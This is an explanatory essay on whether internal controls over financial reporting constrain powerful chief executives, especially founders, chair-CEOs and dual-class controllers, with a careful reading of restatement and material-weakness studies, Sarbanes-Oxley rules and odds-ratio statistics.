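# Founder control, CEO power and the weakness of internal controls

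## Internal controls, and what gives a chief executive power over them

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate and its people, including managers, within their authority. US law requires the heads of listed companies to vouch for the controls that affect the accounts. But the employees who design and run those controls mostly report to the chief executive, directly or through other managers. Since the 1990s, researchers in accounting and finance have been testing whether the controls also constrain the chief executive, and whether they do so less when that person founded the company, chairs its board or holds most of the votes. The question now also matters for AI developers, several of which have founders with unusual control.

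### What a control does

When a company pays a supplier $50,000, one employee might order the goods, a second confirm that they arrived, and a third match the invoice against the order and the delivery note. A manager authorized to spend up to $100,000 then approves the payment. At the end of the month, someone who had no part in these steps compares the company's ledger with its bank statement. Accountants call this division of work the segregation of duties. It works because a theft or an honest mistake gets through only if several people go along with it or miss it.

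Internal control over financial reporting protects a company's published accounts. It covers payments, as well as the rules on when a sale counts as revenue, who may post an entry to the ledger and who checks the estimate of how many customers will never pay. It is narrower than internal control in general, so a company can have excellent financial controls and still launch a bad product, as long as it records the losses correctly.

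A material weakness is a deficiency in these controls, or a combination of deficiencies, serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in its accounts in time. "Material" means large or important enough to matter to an investor. A company can have a material weakness even if its published accounts are accurate. A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so it is evidence that they contained an error. Accountants call a restatement "Big R" if it corrects errors that were material to the earlier accounts. Smaller corrections are "little r" restatements, and a study that counts both kinds together includes some fairly trivial events.

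Most reported weaknesses have ordinary causes. In *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), a review by Audit Analytics, a firm that collects company filings, 71.5% of the management reports that found controls ineffective in fiscal 2021 cited a shortage of trained accounting staff. Problems with segregation of duties came second. Ervine (2025), in *Internal Controls*, lists similar causes from a later KPMG study, with missing documentation at the top. A company may have too few accountants because of a domineering boss or because it lacks money.

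### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals brought down the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Three of its provisions matter here.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated its disclosure procedures. They also state that they have told the outside auditor and the audit committee about significant control deficiencies, and about any fraud, however small, involving managers or others with a significant role in the controls. The audit committee is the board committee that oversees financial reporting, internal control and the auditor.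 Each officer signs a separate copy and may not change the wording.

Section 404(a) requires management to accept responsibility every year for the controls over financial reporting and to give its own assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the year. If management finds even one material weakness, it cannot call the controls effective. The requirement applies to nearly all companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, though a newly listed company may leave the assessment out of its first annual report.

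Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine and report on management's assessment of internal controls. Many companies are exempt, and according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the exemptions depend mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that insiders and affiliates do not hold. A company generally does not need this report if its float is under $75 million, or if its float is under $700 million and its annual revenue is under $100 million. "Emerging growth companies" are also exempt. A company can keep that status for up to five years after listing, but loses it sooner if its revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years, or if it becomes a "large accelerated filer", which requires a float of $700 million and a year of reporting.

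The SEC estimates that under 6% of exempt companies voluntarily obtained the auditor's report in 2024. Cost is the obvious reason. The Government Accountability Office looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change.

The evidence is mixed on whether the auditor's report is worth the money. A 2011 SEC staff study concluded that auditors' testing had generally revealed deficiencies that management had not disclosed. But a more recent study, which the SEC also cites, found no significant change in the weaknesses that management reported or in the quality of the accounts after the SEC exempted a group of low-revenue companies in 2020. The finding on the quality of the accounts is harder to dismiss than the one on reported weaknesses, because managers may find fewer weaknesses when no auditor is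 checking their work, and companies often fail to report weak controls anyway.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require an auditor's report on internal controls only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of reporting. This would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those now covered. George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the five-year wait has nothing to do with size. He gives the example of GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker with a $144 billion float, which already obtains the auditor's report and would no longer have to (Georgiev 2026). Final rules from the SEC's wider programme of company reforms are due in early 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

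### Management override

All of these duties are vulnerable to management override, in which senior managers bypass controls that work on everyone below them. In the example of the $50,000 payment, the chief executive could tell the approving manager to pay a consultancy that has done no work. Every form would still be signed, and the ledger would still match the bank statement. At WorldCom, accountants booked billions of dollars of ordinary network costs as investments because the finance chief told them to, although some of them had objected. Auditing standards treat override as a risk in every company and require auditors to look for it in unusual ledger entries, biased estimates and large transactions with no clear business purpose. Adding forms and approval steps does little to prevent it. It helps if subordinates can refuse without losing their jobs, and if someone the chief executive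 doesn't control will listen to them. The chief executive's power therefore affects how well controls work, even when the written procedures are the same.

### Where a chief executive's power comes from

In this literature, CEO power is a chief executive's ability to get their way against the board and colleagues. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they look for traits that should go with it. Most start from a typology of four sources of power that the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein published in 1992. In *CEO power and corporate strategies*, Brahma and Economou (2023) found that most of the 131 papers they reviewed drew on it.

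- **Structural power** comes from formal position. The usual measure is CEO duality, meaning that one person is both chief executive and chair of the board, and so leads the body that is supposed to supervise them. Pay share belongs here too. It is the chief executive's pay as a fraction of what the top five executives earn together, and a high figure suggests one dominant person rather than a team.
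- **Ownership power** comes from shares and from a tie to the founder. A chief executive with a large block of votes has a say in who sits on the board. Founder status also goes here, because founders often hold large stakes and because directors and staff tend to defer to them.
- **Expert power** comes from knowing the business better than anyone who might object. Researchers usually measure it by tenure, the number of years in the job.
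- **Prestige power** comes from standing in the outside world, such as seats on other companies' boards or an elite education.

Two papers that both report on "CEO power" may have measured different things. A chief executive who is the only company insider on the board is usually seen as weak, because the other directors are independent. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, see such a chief executive as powerful, because no other executive is on the board to give the directors a second account of what is going on. Definitions of founder status also vary. A founder-CEO started the company, whereas a founding-family CEO may be an heir or other relative, but some of the studies that Brahma and Economou reviewed put both in one group. One used a shared surname as a marker.

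Adams and colleagues also tested the effects of such power, using data on 336 large US companies from 1992 to 1999. They measured power by whether the chief executive was a founder, was the only insider on the board, or held several top titles at once. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, and the evidence was strongest for founders. They argue that individual errors of judgement partly cancel out when several people must agree, whereas a powerful chief executive can act on both bad and good ideas without others moderating them, which leads to more very bad results and more very good ones.

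That finding concerns share prices and applies only partly to controls. A bold strategy can produce enormous gains, but if a chief executive's power removes a check on the bookkeeping, the accounts may become less accurate, with no chance of an offsetting gain. However, a founder with a fortune invested in the company may want honest books more than a hired manager does. In theory, either effect could be larger.

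### Votes without ownership

Shareholders usually have votes in proportion to the shares they own. A company with dual-class shares instead issues two or more kinds of share with different votes, usually leaving the founders with more votes per share than the public. Suppose a company has 80 million ordinary shares carrying one vote each and 20 million founder shares carrying ten. A founder who holds all the founder shares owns 20% of the company but casts 200 million of its 280 million votes, or 71%. The gap between the two figures, here 51 percentage points, is called the wedge. It matters because the founder can outvote everyone else while bearing only a fifth of any loss in the value of the shares.

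This founder's company would also be a "controlled company" under US stock exchange rules, meaning that one shareholder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. It must still have an independent audit committee, but the controlling shareholder can decide who is elected to the board from which that committee is drawn.

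### How to read an odds ratio

Many studies of control weaknesses report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

Converting an odds ratio into a probability requires a base rate. KPMG's 2024 study (KPMG 2025) found material weaknesses in 279 of 3,502 annual reports, about 8%, and KPMG (2026) found them in 238 of 3,307, or 7.2%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 7.2% applies to companies with ordinary chief executives and that a study finds an odds ratio of 2 for powerful ones. The odds for the ordinary companies are 238 to 3,069, or 0.078. Doubling them gives 0.155, and dividing that by 1.155 gives a probability of 13.4%. So about 13 in 100 companies with powerful chief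 executives would report a weakness, compared with about 7 in 100 of the others.

The same odds ratio corresponds to a different change in probability where weaknesses are common. The table applies an odds ratio of 2 to the two KPMG figures and to the rates that Audit Analytics found in management reports for fiscal 2021.

| Companies | Base rate | With an odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2025 study | 7.2% | 13.4% |
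| KPMG, 2024 study | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| Audit Analytics, large accelerated filers | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| Audit Analytics, accelerated filers (mid-sized) | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| Audit Analytics, non-accelerated filers (mostly small) | 40.4% | 57.6% |

Newcomers do worse still. In 2021, 55.2% of companies filing their first report without an auditor's opinion said that their controls were ineffective.

Weaknesses also persist. KPMG found that 269 of the 740 companies that reported one between 2021 and 2025 did so in more than one year. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of twenty years of filings, found that repeats made up 76% of the adverse management reports in 2025. A study that treats each company's report each year as a separate observation can therefore appear to have far more evidence than it does, unless its statistics account for the repetition.

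An odds ratio does not show why two groups differ. The SEC notes that small, young and loss-making companies are more likely to have control deficiencies. Young companies are also more likely to have their founders still in charge. A study that did not adjust for age and size could therefore find a large odds ratio for founders even if having a founder in charge had no effect on controls.

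## Chair-CEOs and founder-CEOs in companies caught misstating their accounts

Researchers pair each company known to have misstated its accounts with a company in the same industry, of about the same size, that has no known misstatement. This is the simplest way to keep size from distorting the comparison. They then look up who was running each company. If founders were running many more of the misstating companies, misstatement is associated with having a founder in charge or with something that goes with it. Accounting researchers call this a matched-sample design, and it is much like the case-control studies that medical researchers use for rare diseases.

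### How the matching works

Misstatement is so rare that a random sample of companies is nearly useless for studying it. If 1 company in 100 misstates its accounts in a given year, a sample of 300 will contain about three, too few to learn much from. A researcher who starts with known cases can make them half the sample. This saves a lot of work, because the facts about directors have to be collected one company at a time from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

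In exchange, the researcher gives up the base rate. The researcher chose the sample so that half the companies had misstated, so it can't show what fraction of founder-led companies misstate. The odds ratio is still usable because it doesn't depend on how many matched companies the researcher chooses. Suppose founders run 30 of 100 misstating companies and 20 of 100 matched ones. The odds that a founder is in charge are 30 to 70 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second, a ratio of 1.7. With five matched companies for every misstating one, founders would run about 100 of the 500, and the ratio would still be about 1.7.

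A matched pair contributes nothing to the estimate if founders run both companies or neither. The estimate depends on how many pairs have a founder running only the misstating company, compared with how many have one running only its match. A study of 150 pairs may in effect rest on 50 or 60 of them.

### Companies facing SEC enforcement

*Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, 1996) examined 92 companies that faced SEC actions from 1982 to 1992 for allegedly breaking accounting rules. It compared each with a company of similar size in the same industry. The accused companies were more likely to have a chief executive who chaired the board, and were also more likely to have one who had founded the company. Managers were more likely to dominate their boards. They were less likely to have an audit committee or a large outside shareholder.

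These traits tend to occur together. In a young company, the founder is often both chair and CEO, the directors are colleagues, and nobody has set up an audit committee yet. So the traits may be features of one kind of company more than separate causes of misstatement.

Dechow and her co-authors also looked for motives. The companies seemed to want to raise outside capital cheaply, which is easier when reported profits look good. The researchers found no evidence that managers had manipulated the accounts to sell their own shares at a high price. Both findings fit a founder who needs to raise money without giving up much of the company, but they also fit many hired managers.

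Any enforcement sample is limited by the SEC's choice of cases. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023) used SEC investigation data and found that companies with founder-CEOs were 18% more likely to be investigated. Yet their accounts looked better by other measures. They faced less shareholder litigation and had smaller discretionary accruals, which are the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's ordinary business. If the SEC investigates founders more than their conduct warrants, they will be over-represented among companies facing enforcement even if they misstate no more than anyone else.

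If founders ran 20% of all companies that have misstated their accounts, and the SEC picked those companies up 18% more often than the rest, founders would run about 23% of the companies in the enforcement sample. That would distort the comparison by a modest three percentage points, though the distortion would grow if the agency were also quicker to turn an investigation of a founder into a formal case. The founders' better-looking accruals are harder to discount, because they are direct evidence against the idea that founders generally keep worse books, although accruals reflect the use of judgement within the rules as well as the breaking of them.

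### Companies that restated

Restatements avoid some of this problem because most do not begin with the SEC. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 US companies that had restated their earnings with 159 matched companies. A restatement was more likely if the chief executive belonged to the founding family, and less likely if the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. They describe both relations as statistically significant, large, and robust to changes in the model. Board and audit committee independence made no measurable difference.

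An earlier draft of the paper, Agrawal and Chadha (2003), describes how they chose the sample. They searched news databases for restatements announced in 2000 and 2001 and found 303. They left out restatements made for technical reasons, such as a merger or a required change of accounting method. They matched each restating company with the company in the same broad industry that had the closest market value at the end of the previous year and had made no restatement in the two years before. The sample shrank to 159 pairs, mainly because some companies were missing from the standard databases or had no usable match or proxy statement.

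Most of the remaining restatements were serious. They lowered earnings at 130 of the companies and raised them at 21. The median restatement covered four quarters, and the shares fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement. Regulators prompted 25 of the restatements and outside auditors prompted 15. The other 119 count as initiated by the companies, although in 47 of those nobody could establish who had started the process.

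The draft gives these shares for the two groups.

| Before the restatement | Restating companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| CEO chairs the board | 64% | 62% |
| CEO belongs to the founding family | 26% | 20% |
| CEO has a say in picking directors | 80% | 82% |
| Independent directors, average share of board | 69% | 68% |
| Independent directors, average share of audit committee | 94% | 94% |
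| Independent financial expert on the board | 18% | 44% |
| Independent financial expert on the audit committee | 15% | 33% |

The founding-family result is surprising. The six-point gap amounts to nine or ten companies and was not statistically significant in the draft. The raw shares imply an odds ratio of 1.4, so if 5% of companies with other chief executives misstate their accounts, about 7% of companies with founding-family chief executives would. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a margin of error from about 3 points fewer founding-family CEOs among the restating companies to about 15 points more. The founding-family variable was still insignificant when added to the draft's regressions.

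Two years later Agrawal and Chadha reported the same relation as significant and large. The number of pairs was the same, so the change must come from their measures, their models or corrections to the data. Such changes between draft and publication are not improper, and often happen because referees ask for better tests. But a result that appears in only one version depends on choices that reasonable researchers might make differently, so it deserves less confidence than the word "robust" suggests. The variable also counts heirs, not just founders.

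The result for financial expertise was there from the start and is much stronger. Agrawal and Chadha counted directors as experts if they were qualified accountants or financial analysts, or had worked in corporate finance, for instance as finance chiefs. They estimated that having an expert on the board reduces the probability of restating by 0.30. This figure applies to a pair of companies, one of which restated, not to a company's yearly risk, which is only a few percent to begin with. If the two companies are alike in every measured way, each has a 50% chance of being the one that restated. If they differ only in that one has an expert director, that company's chance drops to about 20%. For an expert on the audit committee, the reduction is 0.22, which leaves 28%.

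They considered whether well-run companies might simply be better at recruiting expert directors. As evidence against this, they noted that companies with experts had not performed noticeably better over the previous three years. The check is rather weak, since a company can be careful with its accounts and still have a few bad years.

Agrawal and Chadha's study shows that going from a mostly independent audit committee to a wholly independent one made no visible difference. It provides little evidence about committees packed with insiders, because there were hardly any. The average audit committee was 94% independent in both groups of companies, and the median one was entirely so, even under a strict definition that excluded former employees, relatives of the chief executive and people doing business with the company. Independence varied more among boards, so the lack of a difference there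 is more informative.

### Does chairing the board matter by itself?

In the same draft, 64% of the restating companies had a chair-CEO, compared with 62% of their matches. The difference was statistically insignificant, even in regressions that controlled for size, past performance and other features of the board. This conflicts with Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, who had found more chair-CEOs among the companies accused by the SEC. Duality could still be harmful. With about 159 pairs, the data are compatible with a true rate of chair-CEOs up to about 12 points higher among restating companies, or 9 points lower. But the result rules out the idea that misstatement is mainly a problem of chair-CEOs. At the time, most American companies of this kind had one, whether or not their accounts were right.

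Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, found by contrast that misstatement was more likely at companies whose chief executive chaired the board. They studied restatements at the end of the 1990s stock market bubble, so their cases come from much the same years as those of Agrawal and Chadha. Misstatement was also more likely at companies that had raised new debt or shares, or whose loan terms required a minimum ratio of profits to interest payments. They put the most emphasis on pay, because the likelihood rose greatly if the chief executive held a very large amount of in-the-money stock options, which are options to buy shares below their current price. Their main argument does not depend on the finding about duality.

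Cambridge Judge Business School (2017) describes a later study by Jenny Chu, Patricia Dechow, Kai Wai Hui and Annika Yu Wang of companies that had manipulated their earnings, in which CEO power was a clear factor. The researchers measured power by whether the chief executive chaired the board, how much more cash pay he or she received than the next executive, and the share of independent directors. A result for all three together could come mostly from the pay gap, so it is better evidence for the broader claim about dominant chief executives than for the claim about duality.

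Goh (2009), in *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, studied how quickly companies fixed known weaknesses in their internal controls. The sample was 208 companies that had disclosed a material weakness between July 2003 and December 2004, just before annual reports on internal controls became compulsory for them. Goh used the auditor's opinions in the first two of those reports to measure speed. Seventy-six companies, which Goh classed as fast, got a clean opinion both times. Another 73 failed the first year and passed the second, and the remaining 59 failed both years.

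In the raw comparison, companies with a chair-CEO repaired their control weaknesses faster, the opposite of what one would expect if a chair-CEO weakens the board. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Goh accounted for other features, including the severity of the weakness, profitability and the rest of the board. The estimated odds of faster repair were still about 1.7 times as high at companies with a chair-CEO, and the result fell only a little short of the usual threshold for significance. Undisputed authority may help a chief executive get controls repaired.

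Companies with separate chairs may have made slower repairs because they were in deeper trouble. Goh recorded who chaired the board at the end of the repair period, to capture improvements in governance made along the way. A company in deep trouble may well replace its chief executive, or give the chair to someone else, as part of the clean-up. The companies with the worst problems would then have separate chairs and slow repairs, and the separation would be a consequence of the trouble. Goh also had to leave out companies that had ended their SEC registration or were failing to file annual reports, and some of those probably had the worst controls of all. Since every company in the study had a material weakness, the results do not show whether chair-CEOs make such weaknesses more common.

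Board independence did matter here. Companies with a larger share of independent directors, outside the audit committee, repaired their weaknesses faster. An increase of 20 percentage points in that share went with odds of faster repair about a third higher. The results on financial expertise differed from those in the restatement study. Goh found no benefit from audit committee members who had worked as accountants, auditors or finance chiefs, but a clear benefit from those who had run companies or supervised finance staff. One possible explanation is that accounting experience helps people spot wrong numbers, while management experience helps them change how an organization works. This is a guess, but plausible because repairing a weakness mostly means hiring people and making them follow procedures.

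These samples are all old. The companies that Agrawal and Chadha studied had restated before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and even Goh's had only just begun to report under it. In *The link between corporate governance and corporate financial misconduct*, Velte (2021) reviewed 98 studies of restatements, fraud and enforcement, including only those with data from 2006 or later, reasoning that research from before and after the Act is not comparable. The evidence for many links between governance and misconduct was inconclusive. More consistent evidence linked less misconduct to expertise on the board and to more women on boards, on audit committees and as chief executives. The newer research therefore agrees with Agrawal and Chadha on expertise but does not settle the older disagreements about boards.

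Part of the difficulty is that companies do not combine the roles of chief executive and chair at random. *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* (Jayaraman, 2021) argues that they weigh the risk of an unsupervised chief executive against the value of a chair who knows the business well, a balance that differs between companies. A board may give the chair to a chief executive it has good reason to trust, while another chief executive may have taken it by force of personality. Both cases appear in the data as duality, and their average association with misstatement could easily be close to zero. On this evidence, an investor who knows only that the chief executive chairs the board can infer very little about whether the accounts are right.

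### Why founder status might matter apart from the chair

A board can replace a founder as chair in one meeting, but it can't take away the founder's standing among employees, many of whom the founder hired. If management override depends on whether subordinates feel able to refuse, this standing could matter more than who chairs the board. An accountant who doubts an instruction from a hired chief executive may consider going to the audit committee, but if the instruction comes from the person who built the company and has proved doubters wrong before, he may conclude that the founder knows something he doesn't. Directors can defer in the same way while meeting every formal test of independence. This would explain why Agrawal and Chadha (2005) found an effect for the founding family but none for independence. It applies less well to heirs, who inherit the family's votes but not the record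 of building the business.

A founder's wealth could make misstatement more or less likely. Efendi and colleagues linked misstatements to large holdings of in-the-money options. If an executive can buy shares at $10 when they trade at $50, each option yields $40. If revealing the truth about the accounts cut the share price to $25, the option would yield only $15, a loss of more than 60%, while an ordinary share would lose half its value. An executive with many such options therefore has a strong reason to keep bad news out of the accounts. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company has a similar but somewhat weaker reason.

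*CEOs on the Edge* (2008) reports nearly the opposite pattern, using a database of restatements kept by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Manipulation was more likely when chief executives owned less stock and held more out-of-the-money options, which are worthless unless the share price rises. Someone with an option to buy at $60 while the shares trade at $50 gains if an inflated profit lifts the price to $70, and loses nothing on the option if the scheme collapses. A large shareholder also gains from the rise but loses money in the collapse. By this reasoning, a founder's stake should discourage manipulation.

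Other evidence points slightly the same way. In the draft by Agrawal and Chadha, executives and other insiders on the boards of restating companies owned a median of 1.9% of the shares, against 3.2% at the matched companies. Bai and colleagues found smaller discretionary accruals at founder-led companies. None of this evidence is strong, and the two results on options conflict about which kind is dangerous. But it makes wealth an unlikely explanation for any harmful founder effect. The founder's authority and the company's youth are better candidates, and family ownership and extra votes can add to that authority.

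A company's youth complicates the link between founder-CEOs and misstatement, because any chief executive of a young company would face the same conditions. A company that has grown quickly may have outgrown its original accounting staff. It is also likely to need new capital, the motive that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney identified.

### What a matched sample cannot separate

Matching controls only for the traits that the researcher matches on. Suppose two software companies are each worth $200 million. One is six years old, loses money and is run by its founder. The other is 25 years old, profitable and on its third hired chief executive. They could be paired under Agrawal and Chadha's rules, which cover industry and market value but not age. If the young company restates its accounts, the pair counts as evidence against founders, although the company's age could explain the restatement just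 as well. Researchers can control for other traits in a regression, as Agrawal and Chadha did with past performance, debt and growth, but only if they have measured them.

In the year before the restatement, the median ratio of operating profit to assets was about 5% at restating companies and 9% at the companies they were matched with. Weak results give any manager a reason to embellish the accounts.

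Separating founders from chairs is harder still. Both the restating companies and their matches would need to include enough founders who do not chair the board and enough chairs who are not founders. About 41 of the restating companies in the draft had a founding-family CEO. If most of those CEOs also chaired the board, only a handful of companies would be left for estimating the effect of the family tie without the chair. The number of useful pairs, those in which only one company had a founding-family CEO, was probably small already. If founding-family CEOs were scattered at random over the pairs, about 33 pairs would have had one only at the restating company and about 24 only at the match, and the whole estimate would depend on the difference between those two counts.

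Agrawal and Chadha took their data on directors from the last proxy statement before the restatement was announced. By then the accounts had usually been wrong for a while, and a company might have changed its board since the misstatements began. They reran the tests on the 109 companies whose announcement came within a year of the earliest year restated, and the results hardly changed, so this problem is probably minor.

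Restatements are also hard to predict from characteristics like these. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* reports that statistical models of restatements tend to have low predictive power, and that few variables are strongly associated with restatements. The exception is whether the company also had to restate the previous year's accounts, which mostly reflects errors that last more than a year.

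The largest gap in this evidence is that it identifies only the misstatements that were caught. The matched companies have no known misstatement, but some may have had wrong accounts that nobody corrected. Agrawal and Chadha assume that serious accounting problems eventually surface on their own and force a restatement. A dominant founder could delay that by discouraging employees or directors from raising the matter. The company would then be counted among those without misstatements, which would make founders look safer than they are. The SEC's closer interest in founders has the opposite effect, because it exposes misstatements at their companies that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. A matched sample cannot show which of the two distortions is larger.

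## Founding families, extra-vote shares and reported control weaknesses

A family that controls a company through extra-vote shares can take money out of it and leave most of the cost to other shareholders. Hettler and Forst's *Disproportionate Insider Control and Firm Performance* covers US dual-class companies from 2000 to 2014. At the median company, insiders held 62.4% of the votes but only 24.3% of the cash-flow rights, the claim on dividends and other payouts. If those insiders overpaid a relative by $1,000,000, they would bear about $243,000 of the cost, and outside shareholders would bear the other $757,000. If the company had a single class of shares, insiders with 62.4% of the votes would also own 62.4% of the company and would bear $624,000.

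With less of their own money at stake, insiders may also want things worth much less than they cost. A private jet that costs the company $1,000,000 a year might be worth $400,000 to the family. Buying it would leave the single-class owners $224,000 worse off and the dual-class owners $157,000 better off.

The example's wedge of 38 percentage points is larger than usual, because it combines two medians that need not belong to the same company. *Disproportionate Insider Control and the Demand for Audit Quality* (Forst and Hettler, 2019), by the same two researchers, reports a median wedge of 28 points in a sample that runs to 2016. On average, insiders in that sample held 57% of the votes and would bear $289,000 of the diverted $1 million.

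A family with most of the votes can often pay a relative's salary openly, without a false entry in the ledger, so it doesn't necessarily need weak financial controls to take money from the company. Weak controls help mainly if the family wants to hide how much it is taking, or from whom. Extra votes also remove one common reason for false accounts, because a chief executive whom shareholders cannot dismiss has less need to hit a quarterly profit target. Hettler and Forst cite work by Nguyen and Xu in which companies with a wider wedge between votes and ownership were less likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. A company that keeps landing just above the forecast may be adjusting its figures. A wide wedge could therefore plausibly lead to more self-dealing and less manipulation of reported profits at the same company.

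### More weaknesses at large US family companies

In *The quality of internal control over financial reporting in family firms*, Bardhan, Lin and Wu (2015) found that family firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had more material weaknesses in their controls than other firms. Family firms with dual-class shares drove the difference. They conclude that some family owners keep controls weak to extract private benefits.

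The finding does not fully support that conclusion. A company could have the same number of control weaknesses because the family wants poor controls, because nobody on the board insists on better ones, or because the company has always run on trust among relatives.

The effect of extra votes is also hard to separate from the effect of the family, because in the United States extra-vote shares nearly always come with a founding family. Villalonga and Amit (2009) cite Nenova's estimate that founding families are the main beneficiaries at 95% of US dual-class companies. Forst and Hettler used a stricter test and found that a founder or the founder's descendants held at least a quarter of the votes at 71% of the dual-class companies in their sample. Researchers can compare family firms with and without extra votes, as Bardhan and his co-authors did, but there are too few dual-class companies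 without a family to show the effect of the votes alone.

Chen, Feng and Li (2020), in *Family entrenchment and internal control*, found that weak controls were associated with more misstatements, frauds and related-party transactions at companies with a family CEO than at other companies. Related-party transactions are deals between a company and its own insiders or their relatives. The study covered companies in the S&P 1500, which adds mid-sized and smaller companies to the S&P 500, in 2004 and 2005, the first two years of compulsory reports on controls.

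Invented numbers can illustrate this comparison of two differences. Suppose that 5% of companies with sound controls misstate their accounts, whoever runs them, while among companies with weak controls the figure is 15% under family CEOs and 8% under other CEOs. Weak controls then add ten percentage points under family CEOs and three under others. A shortage of accountants should increase misstatements about equally in both groups, so a larger increase under family CEOs suggests that somebody is exploiting the weak controls. It could also mean that the weaknesses at family companies were more serious to begin with, and there is evidence of that from Israel.

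Chen and her co-authors then examined what happened once companies had to disclose their weaknesses. Family-CEO companies were more likely than others to repair them, even though a family that profits from weak controls has a reason to leave them in place. The repairs significantly reduced the misstatements and self-dealing. *The impact of high insider ownership on SOX 404 internal controls* (Diala and Houmes, 2019) found the same pattern at companies where insiders owned a lot of the shares. Auditors were more likely to issue an adverse opinion on these companies, judging their controls ineffective, but the companies were also more likely to fix the controls afterwards. Diala and Houmes suggest that entrenched managers avoid scrutiny for as long as they can, but that a public failure lowers the value of their own shares and gives them a reason to act.

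If so, disclosure should work best on families that own a large share of the companies they control. If a bad report cuts a company's value by $100 million, a family with 60% of the shares loses $60 million, while a family with 24% loses only $24 million, even if both have enough votes to decide how the company responds.

The finding on disclosure is relevant to the SEC's 2026 proposal, which would exempt more companies from the auditor's report on controls but keep management's assessment. Large and mid-sized companies started both reports at about the same time in 2004, so the improvement that Chen and her co-authors found could have come from either one.

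### Four companies out of 108

Another comparison provides very little evidence that control by one shareholder weakens financial controls, though it is often cited to show this. The IRRC Institute's *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor’s 1500* (2012), a study by the voting adviser ISS, counted a company as controlled if one person or group had at least 30% of the votes. Of the 114 controlled companies, 79 had several classes of shares with unequal votes and 35 had a single class. At least 38 of the 114 would not have met the stock exchanges' definition of a controlled company, which requires a majority of the votes.

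Over the two most recent years, four of the controlled companies (3.7%) had a material weakness, compared with 26 of the others (1.9%). With two fewer cases among the controlled companies, the rates would have been about equal. The study lists the controlled companies' higher rate among its key findings but doesn't test whether it could be due to chance. The percentages imply about 108 controlled companies and 1,383 others with data, which is enough for a rough test. The odds ratio is 2.0, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 5.9. If control made no difference, four or more of the 30 companies with weaknesses would still be controlled ones about one time in six.

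The follow-up study, *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor’s 1500* (Kamonjoh, 2016), did not repeat the 2012 result: it found no controlled company with a material weakness. The number of controlled companies had fallen by about 8% since 2012, to roughly 105. Pooling the two studies gives four cases among some 213 observations, or 1.9%, the same rate as the other companies had in 2012. This does not prove that there is no effect, because such small counts could easily hide a real difference in either direction, but the 2012 figure alone is very weak evidence of one.

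The finding for the S&P 500 is also based on few companies. The S&P 1500 had only 79 controlled companies with several share classes in 2012, and the S&P 500 makes up a third of that index's companies. Bardhan and his co-authors probably had at most a few dozen dual-class family firms in any one year, and large companies seldom report weaknesses.

The ISS studies are more informative about boards, because those comparisons don't depend on rare events. In 2012, independent directors made up 66% of the average board at controlled companies and 81% at other companies. For audit committees the figures were 98% and 99%, because the rules require independence there regardless of who holds the votes. Kamonjoh found that the share of companies where at least 30% of directors had financial expertise was more than nine percentage points lower among controlled companies. This gap may matter more than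 the one in independence, because Agrawal and Chadha linked expertise, but not independence, to fewer restatements.

Related-party deals in the 2016 study averaged $246 million at controlled companies, five times the average at other companies. Two companies, the metal producer Century Aluminum and the cigarette maker Reynolds American, account for nearly all of that amount, and without them the average falls to $4.2 million. Both had a single class of shares, and the large shareholder at Reynolds was another tobacco company, so the higher average is weak evidence of large-scale self-dealing by founders.

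### Fewer weaknesses in Israel, less misconduct in China

Family firms are easier to identify in Israel than in the United States, because listed Israeli companies must disclose family ties among directors, managers and large shareholders, down to cousins and in-laws. US researchers usually have to piece these ties together from company histories and web searches. Weiss (2014), in *Internal Controls in Family-Owned Firms*, used the disclosures to study 288 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange in 2010 and 2011, shortly after Israel had introduced reports on controls modelled on the American ones. The study counted a company as family-owned if at least two relatives sat on its board or in top management, and 153 companies met this definition.

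Family firms reported a material weakness in 3.0% of their annual reports, and the other firms in 10.1%. The gap is statistically significant and remained after adjusting for size, growth, profitability, foreign-currency business, the choice of auditor and the independence of the board. Weiss then divided the weaknesses by severity, separating those that concerned a single account, such as the estimate of bad debts, from those that affected the whole company, for instance because senior managers overrode the controls.

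| Weiss's sample | Family firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | 305 | 268 |
| Weaknesses in a single account | 2 (0.7%) | 22 (8.2%) |
| Company-wide weaknesses | 7 (2.3%) | 5 (1.9%) |
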